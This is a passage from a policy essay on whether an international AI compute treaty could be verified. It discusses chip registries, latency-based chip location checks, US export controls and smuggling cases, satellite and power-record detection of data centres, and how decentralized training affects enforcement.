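Inspectors could easily recognise an AI chip at the factory, because it has far more high-bandwidth memory than a phone chip and special circuits for multiplying matrices. If tracking failed, governments could order the few plants that make these chips to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that controlling new chips is technically feasible today, though they did not assess the legal and commercial obstacles. A production halt would be ruinous for several very large companies and for Taiwan.

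Taiwan poses another problem because most states do not recognise it and it could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international inspection of its nuclear sites without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for its chip plants.

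American law already makes modest use of these bottlenecks. The Bureau of Industry and Security is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging companies, to keep buyers from ordering restricted chips through design firms that appear legitimate. In November 2026 the bureau made it harder for designers with owners in China and certain other countries to pass those checks.

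### A record of every chip

A chip registry records who holds each AI chip and where it is, from manufacture to destruction. No international registry exists yet, but the MIRI draft describes how one would work.

Inspectors would start counting at the memory, processor and packaging plants and follow each chip until it was installed in a declared facility. Each member state would submit a register of its chips, with their locations, types, serial numbers and the connections between them, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that owners couldn't write off good chips as scrap and keep them.

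Under the draft, members could easily buy chips from one another, but sales to outsiders would be refused by default. Plants that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The register covers only groups of chips above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. For smaller groups, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales and notice when somebody is collecting chips. This leaves a gap, because if one person can bring together twenty groups of 16 chips, the resulting 320 are enough to pass the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three months.

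### Finding a chip by signal delay

A registry shows where a chip should be. An inspector can visit to check that it is there, or a computer can check by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message.

The computer, a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

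maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply over fibre to a server in Singapore. If the reply arrives in 20 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shanghai. Slow equipment or an indirect cable route can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer. Several servers in different countries can narrow the area further, though not to a single building.

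Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the weak point is the chip's private key. Someone who extracts the key can put it in a small device in Singapore, which will respond correctly while the chip runs in Shanghai. A disconnected chip will not respond at all, so monitors also need a rule for how long a chip can go without responding. The method also does not show what the chip is computing.

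Scher and Thiergart thought that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, while remote checks would first need more secure chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues cited an estimate of two to five years for on-chip controls that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret, and knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

Stopping ordinary smugglers does not require security that good. The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to China or other forbidden destinations. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives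 as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Around the start of December 2026, the company went further and announced that customers outside the United States who rent out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for government audits. By then, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one, so American law did not yet require anyone to verify a chip's location.

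Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it would do less than its supporters sometimes suggest. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the version a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and it lets the Commerce Department waive some requirements. Companies could comply through audits or inventories at the buyer's premises. The department would have a year to impose the requirement, which would apply only to exported chips. A treaty registry would also have to cover chips in American data centres, and China would surely insist on that.

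### Four years of export controls

The United States began controlling AI chip exports to China on 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later. These controls are the closest we have to a real test of whether a government can decide who gets AI chips. They also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which lets Washington control what a Taiwanese factory produces.

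The policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set quotas for many countries. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. The Commerce Department also had a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, which it suspended for a year in late 2025.

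President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the US government would take 25%. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial, and capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. By late November Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences. Congress is now considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

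The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, a case against people accused of smuggling AI chips to China, on the same day Trump announced the H200 decision. The smuggled chips included H200s.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 it estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range mostly reflects how little outsiders know about the trade.

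Court cases give firmer figures, but only for people who were caught. The table converts the dollar amounts in three cases into numbers of H100s, at about $31,000 each. These counts are rough because server prices include other parts and some of the servers held newer chips.

| Case | Alleged value | Equivalent in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers widely believed to be Super Micro's, 2024–25 | $2.5 billion sold to one intermediary, at least $510 million of it diverted in a few weeks | 80,000, of which 16,000 in those weeks | One guilty plea; a co-founder pleaded not guilty; one fugitive |
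| Earthmade Computer, 2023–24 | more than $300 million | 10,000 | Owner arrested, October 2026 |
| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper), 2024–25 | at least $160 million | 5,000 | Company and owner pleaded guilty |

The figures in the Hao Global case include attempted exports. Its owner falsified shipping papers, and in a related case workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*, a summary of the Justice Department's announcement. Earthmade's owner allegedly sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore, and the Chinese government was among the buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

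The largest chip-diversion case is relevant to the design of a chip registry. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers, repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. A broker, Ting-Wei Sun, then helped fill a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy an American inspector. Surveillance cameras recorded the conspirators using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so that they could move them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Sun has pleaded guilty. The server maker Super Micro was not a defendant and has denied knowing about the scheme.

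A registry that relied on stickers would have listed those servers as present. An inspector who could plug in a laptop and have each chip sign a random number would have found that the boxes were empty. The timing of audits also matters. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal training, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. Owners who know when the auditors are coming have time to prepare the warehouse.

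Penalties seem lighter in practice than the law allows. Some of the charges carry up to 20 years in prison, but in June 2026 a court sentenced one man to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China unlawfully (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information produces, which might persuade an employee who knew of a $100 million diversion to report it.

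### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia does not need to import them, and for years such rentals were legal. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

The department reversed this position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers access by companies from about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence.

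The rule still applies to a chip after it is sold. If a foreign data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs permission for chips it already owns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports list the parties, the destination, the product and the quantity. These reports are the closest American law has come to a chip registry, but they do not have to include serial numbers.

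The threshold is better suited to slowing down Chinese companies than to enforcing a strict ban. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, so a company renting just under the limit could exceed the MIRI ceiling in less than six weeks. This hardly matters under the higher ceilings, because the same chips would need more than a century to reach 10^27 FLOP.

The rule on remote access may also not survive a court challenge. The Commerce Department had previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

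Governments also sometimes tolerate violations because they want something else from the other side, and a treaty would not change that. One example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

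### Would a treaty leak as badly?

The controls have probably made a difference, since Chinese companies own so little of the world's AI computing power and Huawei paid so much for its site at Horinger. But they have not kept the chips out. If the estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 is right, smugglers moved almost enough that year for a three-month training run slightly larger than Grok-3's.

An advocate of a ban can reply that this is an unfair test. The Chinese government does not accept the American controls and has little reason to help enforce them, and if prosecutors are right, it has bought smuggled servers itself. China would be a member of the treaty, so its own customs officers and police would look for undeclared chips. Chinese companies could also buy chips legally for permitted uses, which would remove much of the commercial motive for smuggling. I find this reply convincing,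 at least for ordinary commercial smuggling.

It does not cover a government that cheats, because a state running a secret project could have its own customs officers help smuggle in the chips. If the ceiling on training compute were low, the state would also need far fewer chips than smugglers move today. The $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 would be enough for about 50 clusters that could each pass 10^24 FLOP in three months. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the same servers combined would need about five years to complete one forbidden run. A registry could therefore miss some chips and still support a high ceiling, but it would have to track nearly all of them to support a low one.

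### How long will the bottlenecks last?

China is the country most likely to build its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it already produces some notable AI chips. Horinger alone could pass 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours. The existing bottlenecks limit China's expansion but no longer keep it below the lowest proposed ceiling.

Chinese foundries cannot buy EUV machines, so they print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older deep-ultraviolet machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. ASML still sells them older equipment and expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The Match Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would restrict these sales further. Its sponsors had wanted to stop ASML's engineers from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the latest version would only require the engineers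 to ask for American permission.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would take longer, and China also has to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. The bottlenecks will therefore probably remain until the end of the decade, but a treaty meant to last for several decades cannot rely on them.

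If China joined the treaty, inspectors would also have to cover the factories in its chip supply chain. Those factories would become dangerous if China later withdrew, because they can go on producing chips for much longer than the few years a chip lasts. Scher and colleagues are therefore stricter about chip-making machines than about chips. Under their draft, members could sell such machines to one another only if the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously, and the council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

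A secret chip factory is a more remote worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build one for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. The builder would need machines that only ASML sells and a source of memory. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, simpler chips from a smaller factory might be enough. Even then, they argue, the factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. This seems right, since 320 H100s would fit in a modest building.

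### Chips already sold

Even perfect control of every chip factory would not affect the chips already shipped. About 1/63,000 of the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2025 could exceed the MIRI ceiling in three months.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, whatever their share of the world's computing power. They are replying to people who expect the danger to fade because newer, faster chips will soon make up most of that power. An H100 does the same number of operations per second after a faster chip comes out. Chips do wear out, but they last a few years, which is long enough for a three-month training run.

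Remote location checks do little to help with this stock either, because an owner who wants to hide chips can refuse to install new software or keep the machines offline. Engineers could fit some existing chips with a separate security processor, but only if they knew where the chips were and had physical access to them. To find hidden chips, inspectors would have to rely on old sales records, informants and physical searches.

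## Could a forbidden training operation be hidden?

A site with 10,000 H100s is hard to overlook unless its owner disguises it, but a site with 100 fits in a shipping container. Either site could train a model that the strictest draft forbids, the larger in three days and the smaller in about ten months. A violator's chance of staying hidden therefore depends mostly on how many chips the forbidden run takes and how long the violator will wait.

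### What gives a data centre away

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night. Much of its cooling plant stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it, and the electricity company can see the load. The builder may also need permits, suppliers keep invoices, and staff might tell friends or family about the site.

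Koopmanschap and Barten examined how a site's physical signs weaken as it gets smaller. The table follows their analysis, except for the top row, which is scaled up from their figures for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Cooling equipment outdoors | What else has a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Ten times as much as in the next row | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
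| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or the ground | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | A great many mid-sized businesses |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents has a large cooling plant for its size. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd.

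Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100s would use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or a hospital, and one with 100 would use the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Less efficient chips make a site easier to see. Huawei's site at Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure in the table. At that rate, a site would reach 10 megawatts with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents.

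Electricity records are a second way to search. Most shops and offices use much less power at night, while a data centre's load hardly changes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. This is probably an undercount, because it misses some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves, but inspectors could visit even a few thousand sites. Pilz and Heim put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. In electricity records, a secret site of that size could look like a business with many freezers.

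A large, steady electricity load doesn't prove that anyone is training AI, because cryptocurrency mines can produce one too. American officials have identified 137 such mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. Monitors also need the electricity company's help, which a cheating government would be unlikely to allow. And an owner can generate power on site, which will look less suspicious if more governments encourage data centres to bring their own supply.

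Other sensors have narrower uses. Aircraft see more detail than satellites, but a government can close its airspace. Seismic sensors placed nearby can pick up the compressors and fans of an underground site, which makes them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country. Intercepted communications reveal little about training at a single site, because the heavy traffic between the chips never leaves the building.

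### Two attempts to find data centres

Most of the evidence on whether satellites can detect data centres comes from one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt centres was a university cluster.

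Four misses are weak evidence. The sample also seems to have contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere between about 3,000 and 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis, which shows that outsiders can find sites of that size but doesn't rule out finding smaller ones.

False alarms matter too. In a country with five million commercial buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would send inspectors to 5,000 sites. They could cope with that if other evidence, such as power records, narrowed the list, but not if they had to repeat the search every few months.

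Epoch AI's researchers drew up a list of candidate sites from public sources and earlier research, then used permits, company documents and satellite images to confirm the details. The sites they located held roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, about 15% of the 20.2 million that existed at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, so the other 85% did not necessarily escape a serious search. A government that could demand sales records and enter buildings would do much better. On the other hand, many of the companies whose sites Epoch AI was looking for issue press releases about their data centres, which makes them easier to find than a hidden site would be.

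### What if the owner is trying to hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that undisguised sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that size. They cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners try to hide them, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They say this part of their analysis is under-investigated and highly uncertain.

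Koopmanschap and Barten also use sales figures to estimate the most computing power anyone could be hiding. Epoch AI could not tie about 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a named company, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of these. A hidden cluster could then be no larger than that remainder.

This limit still leaves enough chips for a very large training run. A million H100-equivalents would be more than Amazon's New Carlisle site had in mid-2026, and at 40% utilisation they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month. But the untraced chips surely belong to many different owners, and anyone who put them all in one place would need about a gigawatt of power. Hidden compute could also exceed the limit, because knowing who bought a chip is not the same as knowing where it is, and a known owner could move some chips to an undeclared site.

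Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, describes three ways in which hidden capacity could build up.

- Smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply-chain records that investigators would normally follow.
- Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it starts, so that they still have unmonitored capacity afterwards.
- Armed forces may keep large numbers of chips at secret sites and refuse to let anyone count them.

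The second of these means that long negotiations could make the eventual search harder. The third is awkward even if everyone is honest, because a government that trains nothing forbidden at its military sites still has to convince rivals who have little reason to take its word.

### People who talk

A secret site still needs people to build it, maintain it and run the training, and one of them could tell inspectors where it is. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, because both have strong precedents and can be used to check many different claims.

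Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can push the frontier forward, so a government would have trouble recruiting the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. This argument is good for frontier research but weaker for a training run just above 10^24 FLOP, because DeepSeek and others have published methods that work at that scale, and competent but little-known engineers could follow them.

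Smaller sites also employ fewer people. A container of 100 H100s might need only a few technicians, and a government could choose them for their loyalty. In a dictatorship they would be risking their lives by talking to a foreign inspector, so rewards alone may not persuade them to. The MIRI draft also promises protection to those who come forward.

Intelligence services can recruit informants, follow payments and intercept messages, and they have exposed secret nuclear plants in the past. It is hard to tell from public information how small a data centre they could find. They may well do better than Clymer's program, but no government will describe what its services can detect, so a treaty's drafters can't count on it.

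Combining several detection methods should improve the odds of finding a secret site. If satellites, power records and informants each missed half of all secret sites, and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same site one time in eight. The misses probably wouldn't be independent against a capable government, because a site on a military base with its own generators and vetted staff would be hard to detect by any of the three methods.

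The longer a secret training run lasts, the more likely it is to be discovered. If a secret site had a 5% chance of exposure in any month, a one-month run would stay hidden 95% of the time, a ten-month run 60% of the time and a five-year run only 5% of the time. The 5% monthly figure is made up, and the risk would presumably be lower for a small site than for a large one. But training at a smaller site would take longer, so the violator would have to keep it hidden for longer.

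### How long would a hidden site need?

The table shows how long a site of each size would take to reach the ceilings in the four drafts, at 40% utilisation.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10^27 FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
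| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

A violator willing to wait a year would need about 80 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP, 800 to reach 10^25 and 80,000 to reach 10^27. The first two clusters would be far too small for satellites to detect reliably. The third would need about 80 megawatts and $2.5 billion worth of chips, making it roughly as large as Horinger.

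Satellites and power records are almost useless for enforcing a strict ceiling like MIRI's, because a site with 10,000 H100s could finish several forbidden runs before inspectors noticed it, and a patient violator would build a smaller one. Enforcement has to rely on informants, intelligence and a registry that tracks each chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly recommended tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers".

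A lenient ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to police with satellites, because nobody could reach it in a reasonable time at a site too small for them to detect. A state might still manage to disguise a site of 80,000 H100-equivalents for a year, but that would be a huge industrial project, with thousands of servers arriving by lorry and many people knowing about it.

Training runs become harder to hide above about 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so under a ceiling somewhat above that, a violator who wanted to finish within a year would need a larger site, which inspectors would probably find if its owner had not disguised it. None of the four drafts sets its ban at that level, which would have prohibited Grok-3's training run but not GPT-4's.

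A strict ceiling can still be useful, because it might stop violators from exceeding it by a factor of a thousand even if they can exceed it by a factor of two or three. A run of 10^27 FLOP is equally hard to hide whether the limit is 10^24 or 10^27. The small violations that inspectors miss would matter little if the danger begins near 10^27, but they could be dangerous if it begins near 10^24, as Scher and colleagues think possible.

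A low limit on chips also simplifies the inspectors' job. Under the MIRI draft, an unregistered group of more than 16 H100-equivalents is itself a violation, so inspectors who find one do not have to work out what the chips were doing.

### Why chips have to exchange updates

Instead of keeping all its chips in one place, a violator might spread them over many buildings, each too small to attract attention. Whether this works depends on how well chips that are far apart can train one model together.

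Usually, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. Each group calculates how the model's internal numbers should change to improve the results. The groups then average these changes and apply the average to every copy, which keeps the copies identical. They normally do this after every batch of data, over extremely fast cables.

An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for decentralized training of a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model as large as DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. A single exchange of data would take about eight days, and training would take about 5,000 years.

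The groups can exchange updates less often. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets each group take up to 500 steps on its own before the groups average their results. This cuts the traffic 500-fold with a small loss of quality. Developers can also compress the updates, for instance by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes.

Less frequent exchanges make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart in between. Each group adjusts its copy to its own share of the data, and averaging these copies gives a worse model than updating a single copy together. The loss grows with the number of groups. With eight groups instead of one, a developer needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much as one group, but this is a rough guess because nobody has tried training with close to that many.

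### Linking large sites

Large companies can avoid much of this loss by laying their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, which would use about ten times the power of the largest site today. The data centres would sit beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States and be connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre.

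A signal needs about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of this network. The sites would process each batch of data in about five seconds and then exchange updates in less than a quarter of a second, so training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. Each link would need about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. In about 100 days, the sites could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 100 times the size of Grok-3's.

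According to Epoch AI, companies still prefer single sites where they can get enough power, because a dispersed network needs more permits, has more points of failure and is harder to run. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 1.5.

Dispersing a training operation in this way does not help to hide it. The smallest of the 23 sites would draw about 300 megawatts, 30 times the size at which Clymer's program stopped missing data centres, and laying the cables would require trenches across several states. But a treaty that limits the speed of a single site needs to count linked sites as one, or a company could legally build a forbidden machine in pieces.

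### Training over the ordinary internet

Much smaller groups have trained models together without special cables. The largest published run of this kind, measured by compute, produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They computed for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates over ordinary internet connections, then repeated the cycle. The chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. (Utilisation in the formula for training compute differs because it also counts delays inside each site.) At least 70 participants joined at some point, and training continued as they came and went.

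Covenant-72B is roughly as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's model, but did a little worse on several other tests. Meta used nearly twice as much data, so the dispersed run doesn't seem to have wasted much compute. But *ImportAI 449* points out that Meta released its model in 2023. A model that performs about as well in 2026 is far behind the frontier.

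Other developers dispute the record. 0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a run with 100 billion parameters as the largest, but that run lasted about two days and covered only 1.1 billion tokens. That comes to about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the compute for Covenant-72B, so the number of parameters alone is a poor measure of how much compute a run used.

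Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok-3. Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but still thinks internet runs are unlikely to catch up this decade. It expects the organisers to run short of chips before bandwidth.

A project could break a strict ceiling without catching up with the frontier, however. The Covenant-72B run already used about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. If the 20-fold annual growth continued, a public project would pass that limit within about three months of the Covenant-72B run.

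Chips outside the usual definition of an AI chip could add to this. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak in 2020. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the same total speed could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues warn against relying heavily on such comparisons, because training a model is very different from simulating proteins, and home computers would probably use a much smaller share of their full speed when training.

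All of these projects were also public. Covenant-72B's organisers recruited strangers, recorded participation on a blockchain and exchanged every update through a single commercial storage service. Investigators could have started with the storage provider's records. Even the smallest participants each had roughly 20 H100-equivalents, more than the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unregistered. So the run is good evidence that dispersed training works, but not that anyone could do it in secret.

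### Could small sites add up to a forbidden run?

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued in 2024 that if cloud companies had to identify customers above a certain amount of compute, evaders would know exactly how small to keep each piece of a training run. Kryś and colleagues call splitting a run this way compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits so that none is large enough to report. No single cloud company would see the whole run, so the companies would have to share information to detect it.

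Rahman (2026) found in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that sites each below the proposed limits could together exceed the limits on training, though at a higher cost than a single data centre. Rahman treats this as a reason to improve the rules rather than abandon them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a critic, Mueller, who says that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over all such infrastructure. The paper describes this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature. According to the paper, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

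Mueller's argument seems too sweeping for now. Nearly all serious AI training uses specialised chips, which a few factories make and inspectors can recognise. A ban would need to control every laptop only if ordinary computers became good enough to train a dangerous model. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change how developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need; if anything, dispersed training needs more.

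### Replies to dispersed training

Ownership can stay concentrated even when the chips are spread out. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Heim and Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough capacity for frontier training, however many sites they use. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much computing power each customer uses and how much data each customer moves. If the companies pooled these records, they could recognise a customer who had split a training run between them.

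This argument is convincing for frontier training by companies. It is weaker for small runs, because smaller and unknown owners hold enough chips for thousands of them, and it does not cover a government that secretly stockpiles chips.

Transformer also suggests that reinforcement learning, a newer training method, may be easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the work is producing the attempts, and machines in different places can do that without constantly exchanging updates. Prime Intellect, a startup, has already used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model. The more a developer relies on reinforcement learning, the less it needs fast cables between sites. The MIRI draft's lower ceiling for post-training would formally cover such work, but inspectors would still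 have to find it.

MIRI has since changed its draft to deal with dispersed training. The original already prohibited linking small groups of chips to train a model together, but an owner caught with one small group could deny that it belonged to anything larger. Under the new version, described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners must also register any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An evader would then have to keep fewer chips at each unregistered site. According to MIRI's simulation, the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites.

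The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so these figures are uncertain. Doubling the cost would not stop a determined government, but having to run five times as many sites might, because each one needs a building, a power supply and somebody to look after it.

If the memory limit is not enough, Barnett suggests lowering the number of chips that owners may keep without registering them. Many more harmless owners would then have to register, and monitoring would become more intrusive. Internet providers could also look for the regular bursts of data that distributed training produces, though Barnett accepts that a competent adversary might disguise them.

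MIRI's argument relies heavily on informants. It estimates that a secret frontier-scale network would have tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it impossible to make sure that none of them would talk. Inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site and might find evidence there that led them to the others. These are strong reasons to doubt that a frontier-scale run could stay secret. But a run just above 10^24 FLOP would need only a few hundred H100s for a few months, and many fewer people would have to keep quiet.

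Finally, if the registry worked, a violator who dispersed its chips could still use only those that went missing before the agreement began or leaked out later. MIRI expects the parties to find a very large percentage of existing chips at the start, leaving few for anyone to hide. If they found 99.9% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 20,200 could do 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half in one place, or in about nine days if dispersal wasted five-sixths of their computing capacity. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take four years in one place and more than 20 years if dispersed.

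## Could inspectors tell what a known data centre is doing?

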